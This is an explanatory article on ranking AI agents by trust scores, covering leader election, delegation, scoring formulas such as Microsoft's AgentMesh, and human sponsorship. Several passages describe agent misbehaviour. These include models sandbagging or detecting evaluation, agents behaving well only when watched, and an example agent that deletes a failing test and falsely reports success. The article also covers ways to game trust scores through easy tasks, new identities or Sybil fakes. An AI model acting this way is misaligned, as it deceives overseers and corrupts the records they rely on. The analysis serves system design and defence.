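# Trust-Weighted Hierarchies of AI Agents: Leader Election, Delegated Authority and Human Fallback

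## What it means to rank AI agents by trust

A trust-weighted hierarchy organises a group of AI agents so that those with the best records lead the others. Each agent has a trust score, a number that summarises how far people and other agents may rely on it. An agent may lead if its score is high enough and it has a sponsor, a named person or organisation that answers for its conduct. The leader divides the work, passes limited permissions to the other agents (the members) and settles their disagreements. A human takes over when no agent qualifies or the leader fails. Software specifications, research systems and older theory supply the parts of this design, but no documented system combines them all.

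An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post of June 2025, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. A multi-agent system uses several agents on one job, mostly so that they can work in parallel. For example, five agents can read five parts of a large program at once, each with its own working memory.

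In early versions of Anthropic's system, a lead agent divided the job by sending its helpers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give each helper an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear boundaries.

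Agents can also get in each other's way. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the software company Cursor let coding agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before claiming a task. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a sturdier method, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. Cursor solved most of this by separating planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. It also tried a role for quality control and conflict resolution, but the role caused more bottlenecks than it removed, and the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. This evidence supports having an agent divide the work more strongly than having one check it and settle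 conflicts. However, it comes from one company, and Lin thinks the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them.

### Origins

The design joins two separate lines of research, the first of which concerns trust between software agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), treated trust as a bet that one agent makes on another. They proposed a "degree of trust" that an agent could use to decide whether to delegate. Their companion paper, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), analysed what the delegating agent hands over, including whether the receiver may pass the task on and who keeps control of it.

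The other line is leader election in distributed computing, where several machines share a task and one of them has to coordinate it. Garcia-Molina (1982), in *Elections in a Distributed Computing System*, studied what such a group should do after a breakdown. One machine must manage the recovery, because two machines attempting it at once would cause "serious confusion". After a successful election, exactly one machine acts as coordinator, and every other working machine can identify it.

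In Garcia-Molina's best-known election procedure, the working machine with the highest identification number wins, regardless of merit. He notes that fairness is unimportant because a working coordinator has no need to give others a turn. He could ignore merit because he assumed that all the machines cooperate and that a broken machine stops instead of misbehaving. An AI agent can keep working and issuing instructions while it is wrong, which is the reason to replace the identification number with a score.

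### The cycle, with five agents

A hypothetical company uses five agents, A to E, to maintain its software. They fix bugs, update old components and test each other's changes. The company's minimum score for leaders is between C's 600 and B's 800, so only A and B can stand for election.

| Agent | Trust score (out of 1,000) | Candidate for leader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Yes |
| B | 800 | Yes |
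| C | 600 | No |
| D | 400 | No |
| E | 300 | No |

Suppose the company wants to replace an outdated encryption library. The full cycle runs as follows.

1. The company scores the agents from their past work and other evidence, which gives the numbers in the table.
2. It checks sponsorship. If nobody answered for A, a score of 900 would not make it eligible.
3. The group chooses a leader. A wins on its score, all five agents accept the result, and B stays in reserve.
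4. A delegates. It gives C permission to edit the payment code, D permission to run the tests, and E permission to read the new code and update the documentation.
5. A and the company's own software monitor the work, both the results (do the tests pass?) and the steps that led to them.
6. The results change the scores. A's score has to move as well, because a bad division of the work is A's mistake and nobody else's.
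7. If A stops responding or falls below the minimum, B replaces it. If B no longer qualifies either, a human engineer takes over.

The sources cover different parts of this cycle. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, covers trust scores, human sponsors and chains of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of what happens after a leader is chosen. It proposes a framework for handing tasks between agents and humans. Under this framework, an agent that passes on part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system should cancel its active permissions along the whole chain. In the example, a collapse in A's score would therefore also stop C, D and E, whose permissions came from A.

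In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, how the group recovers depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A reversible failure may lead to automatic reassignment, so if C makes a bad edit, the task could go to B. An irreversible failure in a critical task calls for an immediate stop or a human decision. They also warn that a task can keep moving between barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods and slower reputation updates to prevent this. Leadership could also keep switching between A and B if their scores were nearly equal.

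### Distinctions that a single score can blur

Trust and reputation are the easiest to confuse. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the "public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability" and trust as a "private, context-dependent threshold set by a delegator". They also describe trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent will do the task within its stated limits and in line with what the delegator actually wants. The two descriptions of trust fit together if the delegator compares this belief with the threshold. By these definitions, A's 900, which everyone can see, is closer to reputation than to trust, despite its name. The company's trust is its decision that 900 is enough for this job. Another company could see the same number and refuse to let A work on its payment code.

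An agent's record also covers only a particular kind of work. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) keeps a separate trust value for each agent in each field and no general average, so an agent with an excellent record in coding starts from a neutral value when it first takes on a medical question. The scores of A to E likewise concern only software maintenance, so the company could not use them to decide who should draft its contracts.

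Believing that an agent is competent is different from believing that it has good intent. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, separate the belief that another agent can do a task from the belief that it will. They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the two, together with a term for favourable circumstances. In perfect circumstances, an agent with 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for willingness scores 0.45, as does an agent with those figures reversed, but the company should respond to them differently. It might give the less able agent easier work or a better model. Training the less willing agent further in the same skills would not make it more willing to do the task, but would improve its ability to do other things instead.

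With a language model, the worry about "willingness" is mainly that the agent will pursue something other than the assigned goal, because its training rewarded the wrong thing or because an attacker slipped instructions into the text it reads. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed, and caution that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. A thousand clean bug fixes are good evidence that B can fix bugs, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a leader's permissions, which it has never held.

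Authority is permission to decide or act, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. Human organisations normally tie them together. Delegation to AI can separate them, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that responsibility then becomes so diffuse that nobody can tell who is at fault. To prevent this, A has a sponsor, a person or organisation that answers for A while A holds the authority.

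Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, further divides responsibility into causal and moral. An agent that relies on another when it could have gone elsewhere is causally responsible for that choice. If A gives the payment code to E while C is available, A is partly responsible for the failure, and A's score can reflect that. Burgess treats moral responsibility as a human judgement about good or bad intent, which only norms or law can make formal. A score cannot settle moral responsibility, so it falls to the sponsor and to whoever judges the sponsor.

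Being listened to is different from being allowed to act. Burgess approaches this difference through promise theory, a framework that he traces to 2004 and to CFEngine, a system in which autonomous software agents maintain computers in data centres. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. An instruction is therefore just an offer, and it has an effect only if the receiver has promised to accept it. So autonomous agents form a hierarchy by voluntarily giving up some of their autonomy, and nobody can impose one on them. Burgess calls leadership a "calibration role", meaning that the leader is the others' single source of shared information. A written rule or a signal could fill the role as well as a boss. On this view, A leads because B, C, D and E each promise to follow it, and the election gives it no power of its own. They promise this partly to save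 effort, since the more they trust A, the less they need to check it.

Promise theory describes agents that can refuse, but current language models may not refuse often enough. Tomašev and colleagues point to the models' tendency to please and follow instructions, which can make a member reluctant to challenge a request from a human or another agent. C might accept a bad order from A simply because it is an order, regardless of A's score.

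None of this gives A access to the payment database. Microsoft's tutorial on its agent toolkit separates "Should I trust it?" from "What can it do?" The first depends on the score, and the second depends on credentials that cover specific actions and expire after 15 minutes. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, make a similar point about tools, that a description of how to call a tool does not make the call authorised or safe. An agent can have either trust or permission without the other. Everyone may listen to A even though it has no right to release new code, while E may hold that right from an earlier task although nobody takes its advice. This combination is risky because A could then get the code released just by asking E.

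### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is a fixed orchestrator, a central agent that the developer chooses in advance. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes such an agent as holding "global decision authority" over the group. Anthropic's lead agent is an example and needs no score or election. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers can trace errors easily by inspecting one agent's decisions, but the whole group depends on that agent, which also becomes a bottleneck. The book recommends this arrangement for well-defined work and teams of three to five agents.

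The company in the example has five agents. It could appoint A as leader, which would be much simpler than ranking the agents and holding an election. Ranking provides an orderly succession, with B ready if A fails, and lets the company change the leader as the evidence changes. These benefits may not justify the extra work for a small, stable team doing routine tasks. They matter more when agents come from different suppliers or when their reliability changes between model versions. An election doesn't remove the bottleneck, because an elected leader has as much to read and decide as an appointed one.

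Equal peers need neither an appointed nor an elected leader, but they run into the same trouble as Cursor did. Markets are another way to divide work. In the Contract Net Protocol (1980), an agent announces a task, others bid for it and the announcer picks the best bid. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) extends this idea by having agents buy partly finished work, add to it and sell it on, with no planner overseeing the whole. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets for large networks because they doubt that central registries of agents can grow large enough.

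Markets still need trust scores because a bid is an agent's estimate of its own ability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that language models often overrate themselves. A bid should therefore also take account of the agent's success on similar tasks. A's trust score of 900 would make its bids more believable, but would not give it authority over how C does its work.

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central control and decentralised coordination as two ends of a range and compares them using the same five agents and underlying model. A trust-weighted hierarchy is near the central end while one leader holds office. Unlike with a fixed orchestrator, leadership can pass from A to B without a developer rewriting the system.

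## Trust scores and how they are computed

To rank its agents, the company needs a rule that turns their records into scores. AgentMesh, the identity and trust component of a toolkit for governing AI agents, has an unusually complete one. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced the toolkit as open-source software in April, and the rule comes from a draft specification that followed in May. The version of the code for the Rust programming language, Microsoft's *agentmesh 4.0.0*, is still a public preview. The specification gives no evidence that agents with higher scores do better work later.

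### The AgentMesh score

The score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and every new agent starts at 500. Microsoft divides the scale into five tiers.

| Tier | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900–1,000 | Highest trust |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Good track record |
| Standard | 500–699 | Default for new agents |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Under observation |
| Untrusted | 0–299 | Restrict or quarantine |

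By default, the system generally permits an agent's actions if its score is 500 or higher, issues warnings below 400 and revokes the agent's credentials below 300. In the running example, A just reaches the top tier. D and E, with scores of 400 and 300, are on probation and below the threshold for ordinary actions. The company would have to lower that threshold before D could run tests or E could update the documentation.

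The total combines five dimensions, each with its own score from 0 to 100. When something relevant happens, such as a reviewer accepting a piece of code, the system sends a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) to one of the dimensions and updates it:

new dimension score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × (100 × signal)

total score = 10 × the sum of (weight × dimension score)

The first formula is an exponential moving average with a factor of 0.1. Each new signal contributes a tenth of the dimension's updated score, and its influence halves after about seven more signals. Microsoft's Rust code, *agentmesh 3.7.0*, starts each dimension at 50 and multiplies their average by ten, which gives the starting score of 500.

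Suppose C, with a total score of 600, fixes a bug and the reviewer accepts the fix. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a successful task sends a signal of 1 to both policy compliance and output quality. The dimension scores below are invented, but the weights are Microsoft's.

| Dimension | Weight | Before | After | Contribution to the new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
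| Policy compliance | 0.25 | 80 | 0.9 × 80 + 10 = 82 | 205 |
| Security posture | 0.25 | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Output quality | 0.20 | 50 | 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55 | 110 |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 1.00 | 600 | | 615 |

If the reviewer had rejected the fix, only output quality would have received a signal, because C might still have followed all the rules. Quality would have dropped to 45 and the total to 590. A success therefore raises C's total by 15 points, and a failure lowers it by 10. At these values, C could fail more than half of its tasks and its total would still rise on average, as long as it succeeded in over 40%.

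Scores also fall when nothing happens. AgentMesh subtracts 2 points for every hour since the last positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. Over an idle weekend of 60 hours, A would drop from 900 to 780 and B from 800 to 680. If the company required 700 for leaders, B would no longer qualify as the reserve leader by Monday morning, although nothing else about it had changed. The decay is meant to stop agents from keeping high scores because of old successes, but it applies equally to agents that have only been idle for a few days.

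Microsoft's documents give different rates at which an idle agent loses points. Under the *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, an agent loses nothing for the first seven idle days, then 2 points a day. The TypeScript version multiplies the score by 0.95 every hour, which leaves 29% of it after a day. After one idle day, A's score of 900 would be 852 under the specification, 900 under the guide and the equivalent of 263 in TypeScript.

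### Penalties for partners and alarms for sudden changes

When an agent breaks a rule, AgentMesh rates the severity from 0 to 1 and subtracts up to 100 points. It then penalises the agents that have worked with the offender:

partner's loss = 100 × severity × interaction weight × 0.3 × 0.5^hops

The interaction weight is the number of past interactions divided by 100, with a maximum of 1. Direct partners are one hop away and partners of partners are two hops away, where the penalty stops. If C commits a violation of severity 0.5, it loses 50 points, and a partner with at least 100 past interactions loses 7.5. Microsoft's tutorial gives the same two figures, but its sample code records only two interactions, so by the formula the partner should lose no more than 0.15 points.

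The penalty makes sense if the partners helped the offender or picked up a malicious instruction from it. But the formula counts interactions regardless of what happened in them. If D spent its 100 interactions testing C's code and reporting the mistakes, it would still lose 7.5 points. A leader is especially exposed to this penalty because it works with every agent.

AgentMesh also looks for sudden changes in behaviour, which might mean that someone has taken over an agent. It compares the mix of actions in the past hour with the mix over the past 30 days, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

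divergence = the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all types of action

Here p is an action's share of the recent mix and q is its share of the older one. Identical mixes give 0, and any value above 0.5 triggers an alert. Suppose half of D's actions are normally file reads and half are test runs. An hour with 90% file reads gives 0.37 and no alert, while an hour of only file reads gives 0.69 and triggers one.

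The detector reacts much more strongly to new kinds of action. If one action in twenty is of a type that D has never used before, the result is about 0.95, because q is almost zero. The detector would catch a hijacked agent that starts sending files to an outside server, but it would also flag D whenever the company gave it a new tool. It would miss a hijacker who kept to D's usual mix of reading and testing, no matter what D read.

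### One success against fifty

A useful way to test a scoring method is to compare its scores for a newcomer that has completed one task successfully and a veteran with fifty successes and two failures. Most people would trust the veteran more. The table shows how several methods score the two records. Where it gives a range, the score is lowest if the veteran's failures came last and highest if they came first.

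| Method | Newcomer (1 success) | Veteran (50 successes, 2 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentMesh with the specification's weights | 522.5 | 686 to 724 |
| AgentMesh, Rust code 3.7.0 | 550 | 903 to 997 |
| Simpler AgentMesh rule, Rust code 3.2.2 | 510 | 900 |
| Share of successes | 100% | 96% |
| Bayesian average | 67% | 94% |
| Bayesian cautious estimate | 22% | 89% |
| Graph-based score (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.065 |

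The first two rows should match, but the Rust code ignores the specification's five weights. It averages only the dimensions that have received signals, whereas the first row assumes that dimensions without signals stay at 50. As a result, a record that earns the veteran "standard" or "trusted" under the specification earns it "verified partner" in the code. Under the specification's weights, an agent that only completes tasks can't score above 725, because three of the five dimensions stay at 50.

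An older release, Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.2.2*, has a simpler rule that adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 50 for a failure, so an agent needs five successes to make up for each failure. This is much stricter than the moving average, under which C's score could rise while it failed most of its tasks.

Only the plain share of successes ranks the newcomer above the veteran, because it ignores the number of results. A Bayesian score accounts for that number by starting from an initial belief and updating it with each result. In a simple version, every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely at first. After s successes and f failures, the average estimate of the agent's success rate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), which gives 2/3 for the newcomer and 51/54 for the veteran.

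The calculation also shows how uncertain each estimate is. There is a 5% chance that the newcomer's true success rate is below 22%, and a 5% chance that the veteran's is below 89%. A company that wants to avoid bad leaders could rank its agents by these cautious estimates. Microsoft calls its TypeScript score "Bayesian-inspired", but the running score adds 0.05 for each success and subtracts 0.1 for each failure. The code also reports the share of successes and doesn't estimate uncertainty.

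AgentMesh's moving average favours agents with longer records, but it soon stops distinguishing between long ones. Two failures leave output quality at 81 whether they follow fifty successes or five thousand. The Rust code counts the signals but doesn't use the count in the score. The quality score of an agent with a steady 90% success rate will also typically vary by about 7 points either way by chance, which moves the total by 14, so a company that elected its leader on a gap of 10 points would mostly be rewarding luck.

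The Bayesian score has the opposite weakness, since it responds slowly to new failures when an agent has a long record. If an agent with 5,000 successes suddenly fails 100 times in a row, its average estimate is still 98%. Under AgentMesh, ten failures in a row would cut a perfect quality score to 35. A company can combine the two approaches by gradually discounting old results in the Bayesian count, but it then has to decide how quickly to discount them.

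### Scores from a network of known agents

Graph-based scores measure how well each agent is connected to a few agents that people already trust, called seeds. Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, proposes such a score for agents that keep records of their interactions, each signed by both sides. The records form a network in which more interactions between two agents mean a stronger link.

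One of his two methods treats the links as pipes and calculates how much could flow from the seeds to a given agent. The other simulates 10,000 random walks that begin at the seeds and counts how often they reach the agent. Either way, the result is a number between 0 and 1. Iftode then multiplies three factors:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity is the result from the network divided by 3. Integrity is the share of the agent's chain of records that comes before the first gap or invalid signature. Diversity is the number of different partners divided by 5, capped at 1. An agent with no path from a seed scores zero, however good its records look.

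For the table, suppose there is one seed, which has worked only with the newcomer and the veteran. The veteran receives 52 of the 53 units of flow, so its connectivity is about 0.33. It has only one partner, so its diversity is 0.2 and its score is 0.065. The newcomer's score is 52 times smaller.

However, the veteran leads only because it has had more interactions. The network records that an interaction took place but not how it went, so an agent with fifty failures and two successes would earn the same 0.065. The formula also seems to contain an error. Iftode describes the divisor of 3 as the number of independent paths an agent needs for full credit, but neither method counts paths. Both methods return at most 1, so dividing by 3 limits ordinary agents to one third, while seeds get 1 by definition.

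*SwarmScore V1*, a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, scales an agent's score by the volume of its work. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another draft posted there, leaves the formula to private companies modelled on credit bureaus. A score of 800 therefore means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

### Hard cases

A new agent in AgentMesh has 500 points, and an agent with a long, mediocre record might have the same score. The score doesn't show whether the company knows nothing about an agent or knows that it is average. The difference matters because the company could learn about the new agent by giving it test tasks, but would learn little from testing the other agent further.

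Newcomers also have trouble getting started. In a companion specification, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), agents by default require a score of 700 before they fully cooperate with another agent. A newcomer would need 21 successful tasks in a row to reach that score, mostly without help from its peers. In *AgentReputation* (2026), Chishti, Oyinloye and Li suggest demonstration tasks, work in a closed-off environment or a larger deposit that the newcomer loses if it performs badly. All three options burden honest newcomers to guard against dishonest ones, and the paper leaves open which works best.

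A more basic problem with a single score is that an agent can be good at one task and bad at another. Chishti and colleagues imagine an agent that has done 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, confirmed by automated tests. A second agent has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audits checked by human experts. Someone needs an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. If the score pools all tasks, the first agent scores higher, at 92% against 87%, although the second is clearly the better choice.

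Their solution resembles the separate trust values for each field in the previous section, but their "reputation card" for each kind of work also records how strict the checks were. The design is sensible but untested, and it leaves less evidence for each kind of work. An agent with 80 results in total may have only 30 that count for a particular job, and an agent that has never led has an empty card for leading.

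A weighted sum can also hide a serious weakness behind strengths. Suppose A has 90 in every dimension and then starts to fail every task. Since failures only affect output quality, they alone can never push its total below 720, which is still "trusted". *Contextual Trust Evaluation for Robust Coordination in Large Language Model Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has a related problem. It bases a quarter of an agent's score on how little its results vary, so an agent that always fails gets full marks for consistency. Iftode avoids hiding weaknesses by multiplying his factors, so that a factor near zero pulls down the whole score, but one faulty measurement can then ruin a good agent's score.

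Now suppose the company replaced the model behind A last night. An AgentMesh identity has fields such as a name, a cryptographic key and a sponsor, but none that records the model, so the new model inherits the 900 points the old one earned. If it uses the same mix of actions, the detector for sudden changes does not trigger, even if the work is much worse. With 90 in every dimension, A would need eight failures in a row to fall below B's 800, and it would lead the group until then.

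The company could reset the score whenever the model changes, but then it would lose an experienced leader with every upgrade, and it might put off upgrades that fix faults. As a compromise, it could keep a tenth of the old evidence. In the Bayesian version, fifty successes and two failures would become 5 and 0.2, and the average estimate would drop from 94% to 83%. The new model would start with some trust, and its first results would strongly affect its score.

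The last case is an agent that behaves well because it is being watched. If its record matches an honest agent's, every formula gives the two the same score, so the company has to collect different evidence, for example through checks that the agent can't predict. Iftode recommends recording an agent's actions in the surrounding infrastructure, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Both measures cost money and slow the work down. They also show only how the agent behaves under the new checks, which is a reason to limit what even a high-scoring agent may do.

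### How agents can game the score

The easiest way to game a trust score is to build a record on simple tasks. In AgentMesh, correcting 21 spelling mistakes would raise an agent's score from 500 to 700, the same as 21 difficult repairs to the payment code. The specification lets each signal carry a weight for its importance, but the Rust code doesn't use that weight when it updates the score. An agent with a high score can then misuse it and recover, because even the most severe violation deducts only 100 points. Each positive signal adds 5 by default, so twenty of them make up the loss.

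Microsoft's calibration guide counts successes and failures in production work three times as much as those in other work. This helps, but somebody has to judge how important each task is, and agents may avoid difficult tasks where they could lose the most. The guide also limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before an agent can move up a tier. The seven-day wait would slow an agent that farms easy tasks, but it would also delay an excellent newcomer that the company needs immediately.

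An agent with a bad record can also come back under a new identity. The specification requires a starting score of 500 for every agent, so one that has fallen to 320 and is close to losing its credentials would gain by starting over. Any system that scores newcomers above its worst members creates this incentive. The calibration guide therefore contradicts the specification and starts unregistered agents at 200, registered agents without a sponsor at 450, and those with a verified sponsor at 600. Low starting scores make a new identity less attractive, but they also keep out honest agents that nobody knows yet. Sponsorship shifts part of the burden to a person, who has to be willing to answer for the agent.

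The third method, called a Sybil attack, uses many fake identities that support one another. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) gives a simple example from networks whose members do work for each other. An agent does 10 units of honest work for a victim, who begins to believe its reports. It then invents three identities and reports that each has done 10 units of work for it. The victim now trusts the fake identities and does work for them, and they never have to do any work in return.

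Transitive trust means that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A also trusts C to some degree. Seuken and Parkes prove that when members can't verify each other's reports and have no ties from outside the network, any system with a strong form of transitive trust is open to strongly profitable Sybil attacks. A weaker form can withstand those attacks but is still open to milder ones. A designer therefore has to give up some protection or some of the benefit of recommendations.

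Iftode's rule that agents without a path from a seed score zero keeps a group of fakes with no outside contacts from gaining trust, but an agent with one real contact can still inflate its score. The veteran in the table, for example, scores 0.065 because its only partner is the seed. Under Iftode's formulas, it could create five fake identities and exchange 52 made-up interactions with each, while the five also interact with each other. Its diversity would rise from 0.2 to 1, because the formula counts fake partners the same as genuine ones, and its score would rise fivefold to 0.33. The same flow from the seed would reach each fake through the veteran, so all five would also score 0.33, the highest possible score for a non-seed agent.

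AgentMesh avoids most of this because trust doesn't pass from one agent to another by default. Each pair must establish it separately, which is easy for five agents (ten pairs) but burdensome for a thousand (almost 500,000 pairs). Endorsements are a partial exception, since an agent may accept a peer with a lower score if a trusted authority has endorsed that peer. Microsoft hasn't yet added signatures to endorsements and warns that malicious endorsers can make up claims.

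An attacker can also use fake identities to make AgentMesh penalize a rival. Seven throwaway agents could each send 100 harmless requests to agent A and then commit the worst possible violation. As a direct partner, A would lose 15 points for each violation, or 105 in total, although it had done nothing wrong. AgentMesh could prevent this by ignoring contacts that the offender started, but that would also protect an agent that knowingly accepts work from offenders.

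### Where the specification contradicts itself

One of AgentMesh's design principles is to "fail closed". If the system can't verify an agent's identity or trust, it must refuse access rather than fall back on a permissive default. Yet in the specification's table of failures, a failed score lookup returns 500, which is the default threshold for allowing actions. Whenever the database was down, the system would treat an agent with 250 points, whose credentials it should revoke, as an acceptable newcomer, so that agent would benefit from bringing the database down.

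The damage is limited because a score of 500 is below the default threshold of 700 between agents, and a score alone doesn't give access to any particular file or tool. But if the lookup for A fails, its score drops from 900 to the default of 500, and the group might replace a good leader because of a database error.

A safer rule would return no score and refuse the action. This wouldn't block agents for being new, since they receive 500 points when they register and the database should contain them. However, an outage would stop every agent, including the leader, until the database recovered or a human took over. The company might prefer to use the last known score for a few minutes when an agent is reading documentation, but stopping is probably better for changes to the payment code.

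The other contradiction concerns the handshake, in which two agents check each other's identity. The replying agent includes a self-reported trust score. The identity specification requires the trust score to meet a threshold but doesn't specify which score, and it calls for checks against the central registry only if there is one. A developer who followed only this specification and had no registry would have only the agent's self-reported score to rely on.

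The companion specification closes this gap by forbidding the use of self-reported scores for access decisions and requiring rejection of the handshake if there is no registry. The self-reported score is then unnecessary for the decision, and removing it would be the simplest way to prevent mistakes. The signed cards that agents use to advertise themselves include a similar score, which defaults to the maximum of 1.0. The signature proves which key signed the card, but an agent can still sign an inflated score.

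## Sponsorship: who answers for an agent

A's score of 900 is only a forecast. If A's plan takes the payment system down, customers will want an explanation and perhaps their money back. A score can't provide either, so somebody has to answer for the agent.

That is the sponsor's job. A voucher instead loses some of its own standing if the agent it vouches for misbehaves. The company's head of payments could sponsor A without having a trust score herself. A could vouch for a newcomer, although no court or customer could hold A to account. The terms are easy to confuse because Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the part of the governance toolkit that controls running agents, calls a voucher a "sponsor agent".

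### Owners, sponsors and managers

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage who can sign in to which systems, and Entra Agent ID extends this service to AI agents. Microsoft separates the technical administration of an agent from accountability for its purpose.

| Role | Usual holder | Powers | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Developer or IT administrator | Change settings and credentials, add owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable or delete the agent | No |
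| Sponsor | Product manager or team lead | Decide whether to keep the agent, request access for it, disable it, change its sponsors | Yes |
| Manager | The agent's superior in the organisation | Request access for the agent's user account | No |

Suppose the head of payments sponsors agent A and a developer owns it. A starts rewriting files unrelated to its task. The sponsor judges whether this behaviour is expected and can disable A, but only the owner can replace its credentials. These roles are not fully separate, because an owner can also add sponsors. If the head of payments refused to justify more access for A, the developer could add a colleague who would.

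Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who can switch A back on. One passage limits this to owners, but another lists it among the sponsor's powers. If only owners can do it, a sponsor who disables A by mistake may have to find an administrator, because agents aren't required to have an owner. If sponsors can too, one of them could reverse a shutdown that the owner ordered for good reason.

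If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor. This keeps the sponsor field from being left blank, but the employee may know little about the agent. Entra exempts administrators so that they don't become responsible for every agent they set up.

When a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*. Without this rule, nobody could request access for the agent, and a security team would have no one to call about it. But the manager may never have heard of the agent. If three engineers with 12 agents each left the same team, their manager would have to answer for 36 more agents. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer only for people who leave, so an engineer who moves to another department could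 remain the sponsor of agents she no longer works with until somebody changes the entry.

For a leader, the company could treat the manager as a temporary sponsor and let B lead until someone who knows A's work agrees to take over as sponsor. The company would then be without A as leader for a few days.

### How AgentMesh ties agents to people

AgentMesh also requires a human sponsor for every agent. Microsoft explains in its specification that nobody can hold an AI agent legally or organisationally accountable, so every action has to trace to a responsible person.

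The required check is very weak. The sponsor's email address only has to contain "@", so "@" on its own would pass. Microsoft recommends but does not require independent verification, for example through a confirmation email or a company directory, before an agent's score rises above the standard tier. Yet one of the specification's design principles is that accountability traces to a "verified person". The company could close this gap by barring agents with unverified sponsors from standing for election.

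Even a verified sponsor may not have agreed to the role. The agent has a cryptographic key for signing its messages, but its identity record needs no signature from the sponsor. A developer could enter the address of the head of payments without asking her. A confirmation email would at least alert her, and a statement signed by her that lists the agent's permissions would be better evidence in a later dispute.

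When an AgentMesh agent creates another agent, the new one inherits its creator's sponsor. If A creates a helper to search error logs, the head of payments answers for that helper as well. This ensures that every new agent has a sponsor, but the number of agents a sponsor answers for can grow quickly. If A created four helpers, each of them created four more, and those did the same, the head of payments would answer for 84 additional agents without having approved any of them.

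Microsoft's tutorial *Trust and Identity* shows a sponsor limited to 10 agents and three levels of delegation. Its sample code checks the 10-agent limit when a developer creates an agent directly, but not when one agent creates another. The specification limits the depth of delegation but not the number of agents per sponsor. It also has no counterpart to Entra's rule for sponsors who leave, although its registry can list all the agents under a given email address.

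Inheritance also doesn't cover work that A gives to C, which already has its own sponsor. If C breaks the payment code while following A's instructions, each sponsor can reasonably blame the other. One solution is for A's sponsor to answer for the instructions and C's sponsor for how C carried them out. That requires a record of what A told C. Srinivasan (2026) points out that without a record of the instructions and data passed between agents, a court has no basis for dividing the fault. The company that deployed the first agent may not know which other agents worked for that agent further down the chain.

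### A vouches for a newcomer

In an example of vouching from Microsoft's hypervisor, an agent that scores 0.92 out of 1 backs another that scores 0.45. Agents normally need more than 0.60 to make reversible changes, but the backing lets the weaker agent make them early. If the weaker agent then violates the intent of its task, the hypervisor demotes and isolates it and takes some of its backer's stake.

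Suppose a newcomer, F, joins the company's group with the usual 500 points, or roughly 0.50 on the hypervisor's scale. A vouches for F and stakes 120 of its 900 points (an invented figure), so F may now edit test files. F can't get a test to pass, so it deletes the test and reports that the repair is finished. The company rates this as a violation of severity 0.5, so F loses 50 points under AgentMesh's rule and drops to 450. A loses its stake and drops to 780. B, with 800, is now the highest-scoring candidate and can take over as leader.

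Some loss for A makes sense, because it judged F badly. But A loses more than twice as much as the agent that deleted the test, and A's skill at planning repairs hasn't changed. A smaller stake would be fairer to A but would make its recommendation less informative.

If F had honestly attempted a repair that didn't work, A would have kept its stake, because the hypervisor's rule covers only violations of intent. The company has to decide whether F violated intent or failed honestly, which can be hard if F deleted the test because it misunderstood the instructions.

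The penalty also discourages vouching altogether. With a 10% chance that F commits a violation, A loses 12 points on average by backing it. Microsoft describes no reward for a good recommendation, so an agent that maximized only its own score would never vouch for anyone. To offset A's average loss, Microsoft would have to give it about 13 points each time F committed no violation.

Another problem is that A could pledge the same reputation several times. If it staked 120 points on each of ten newcomers, it would have promised 1,200 points while owning 900. The hypervisor can cap each voucher's total exposure, but doesn't by default.

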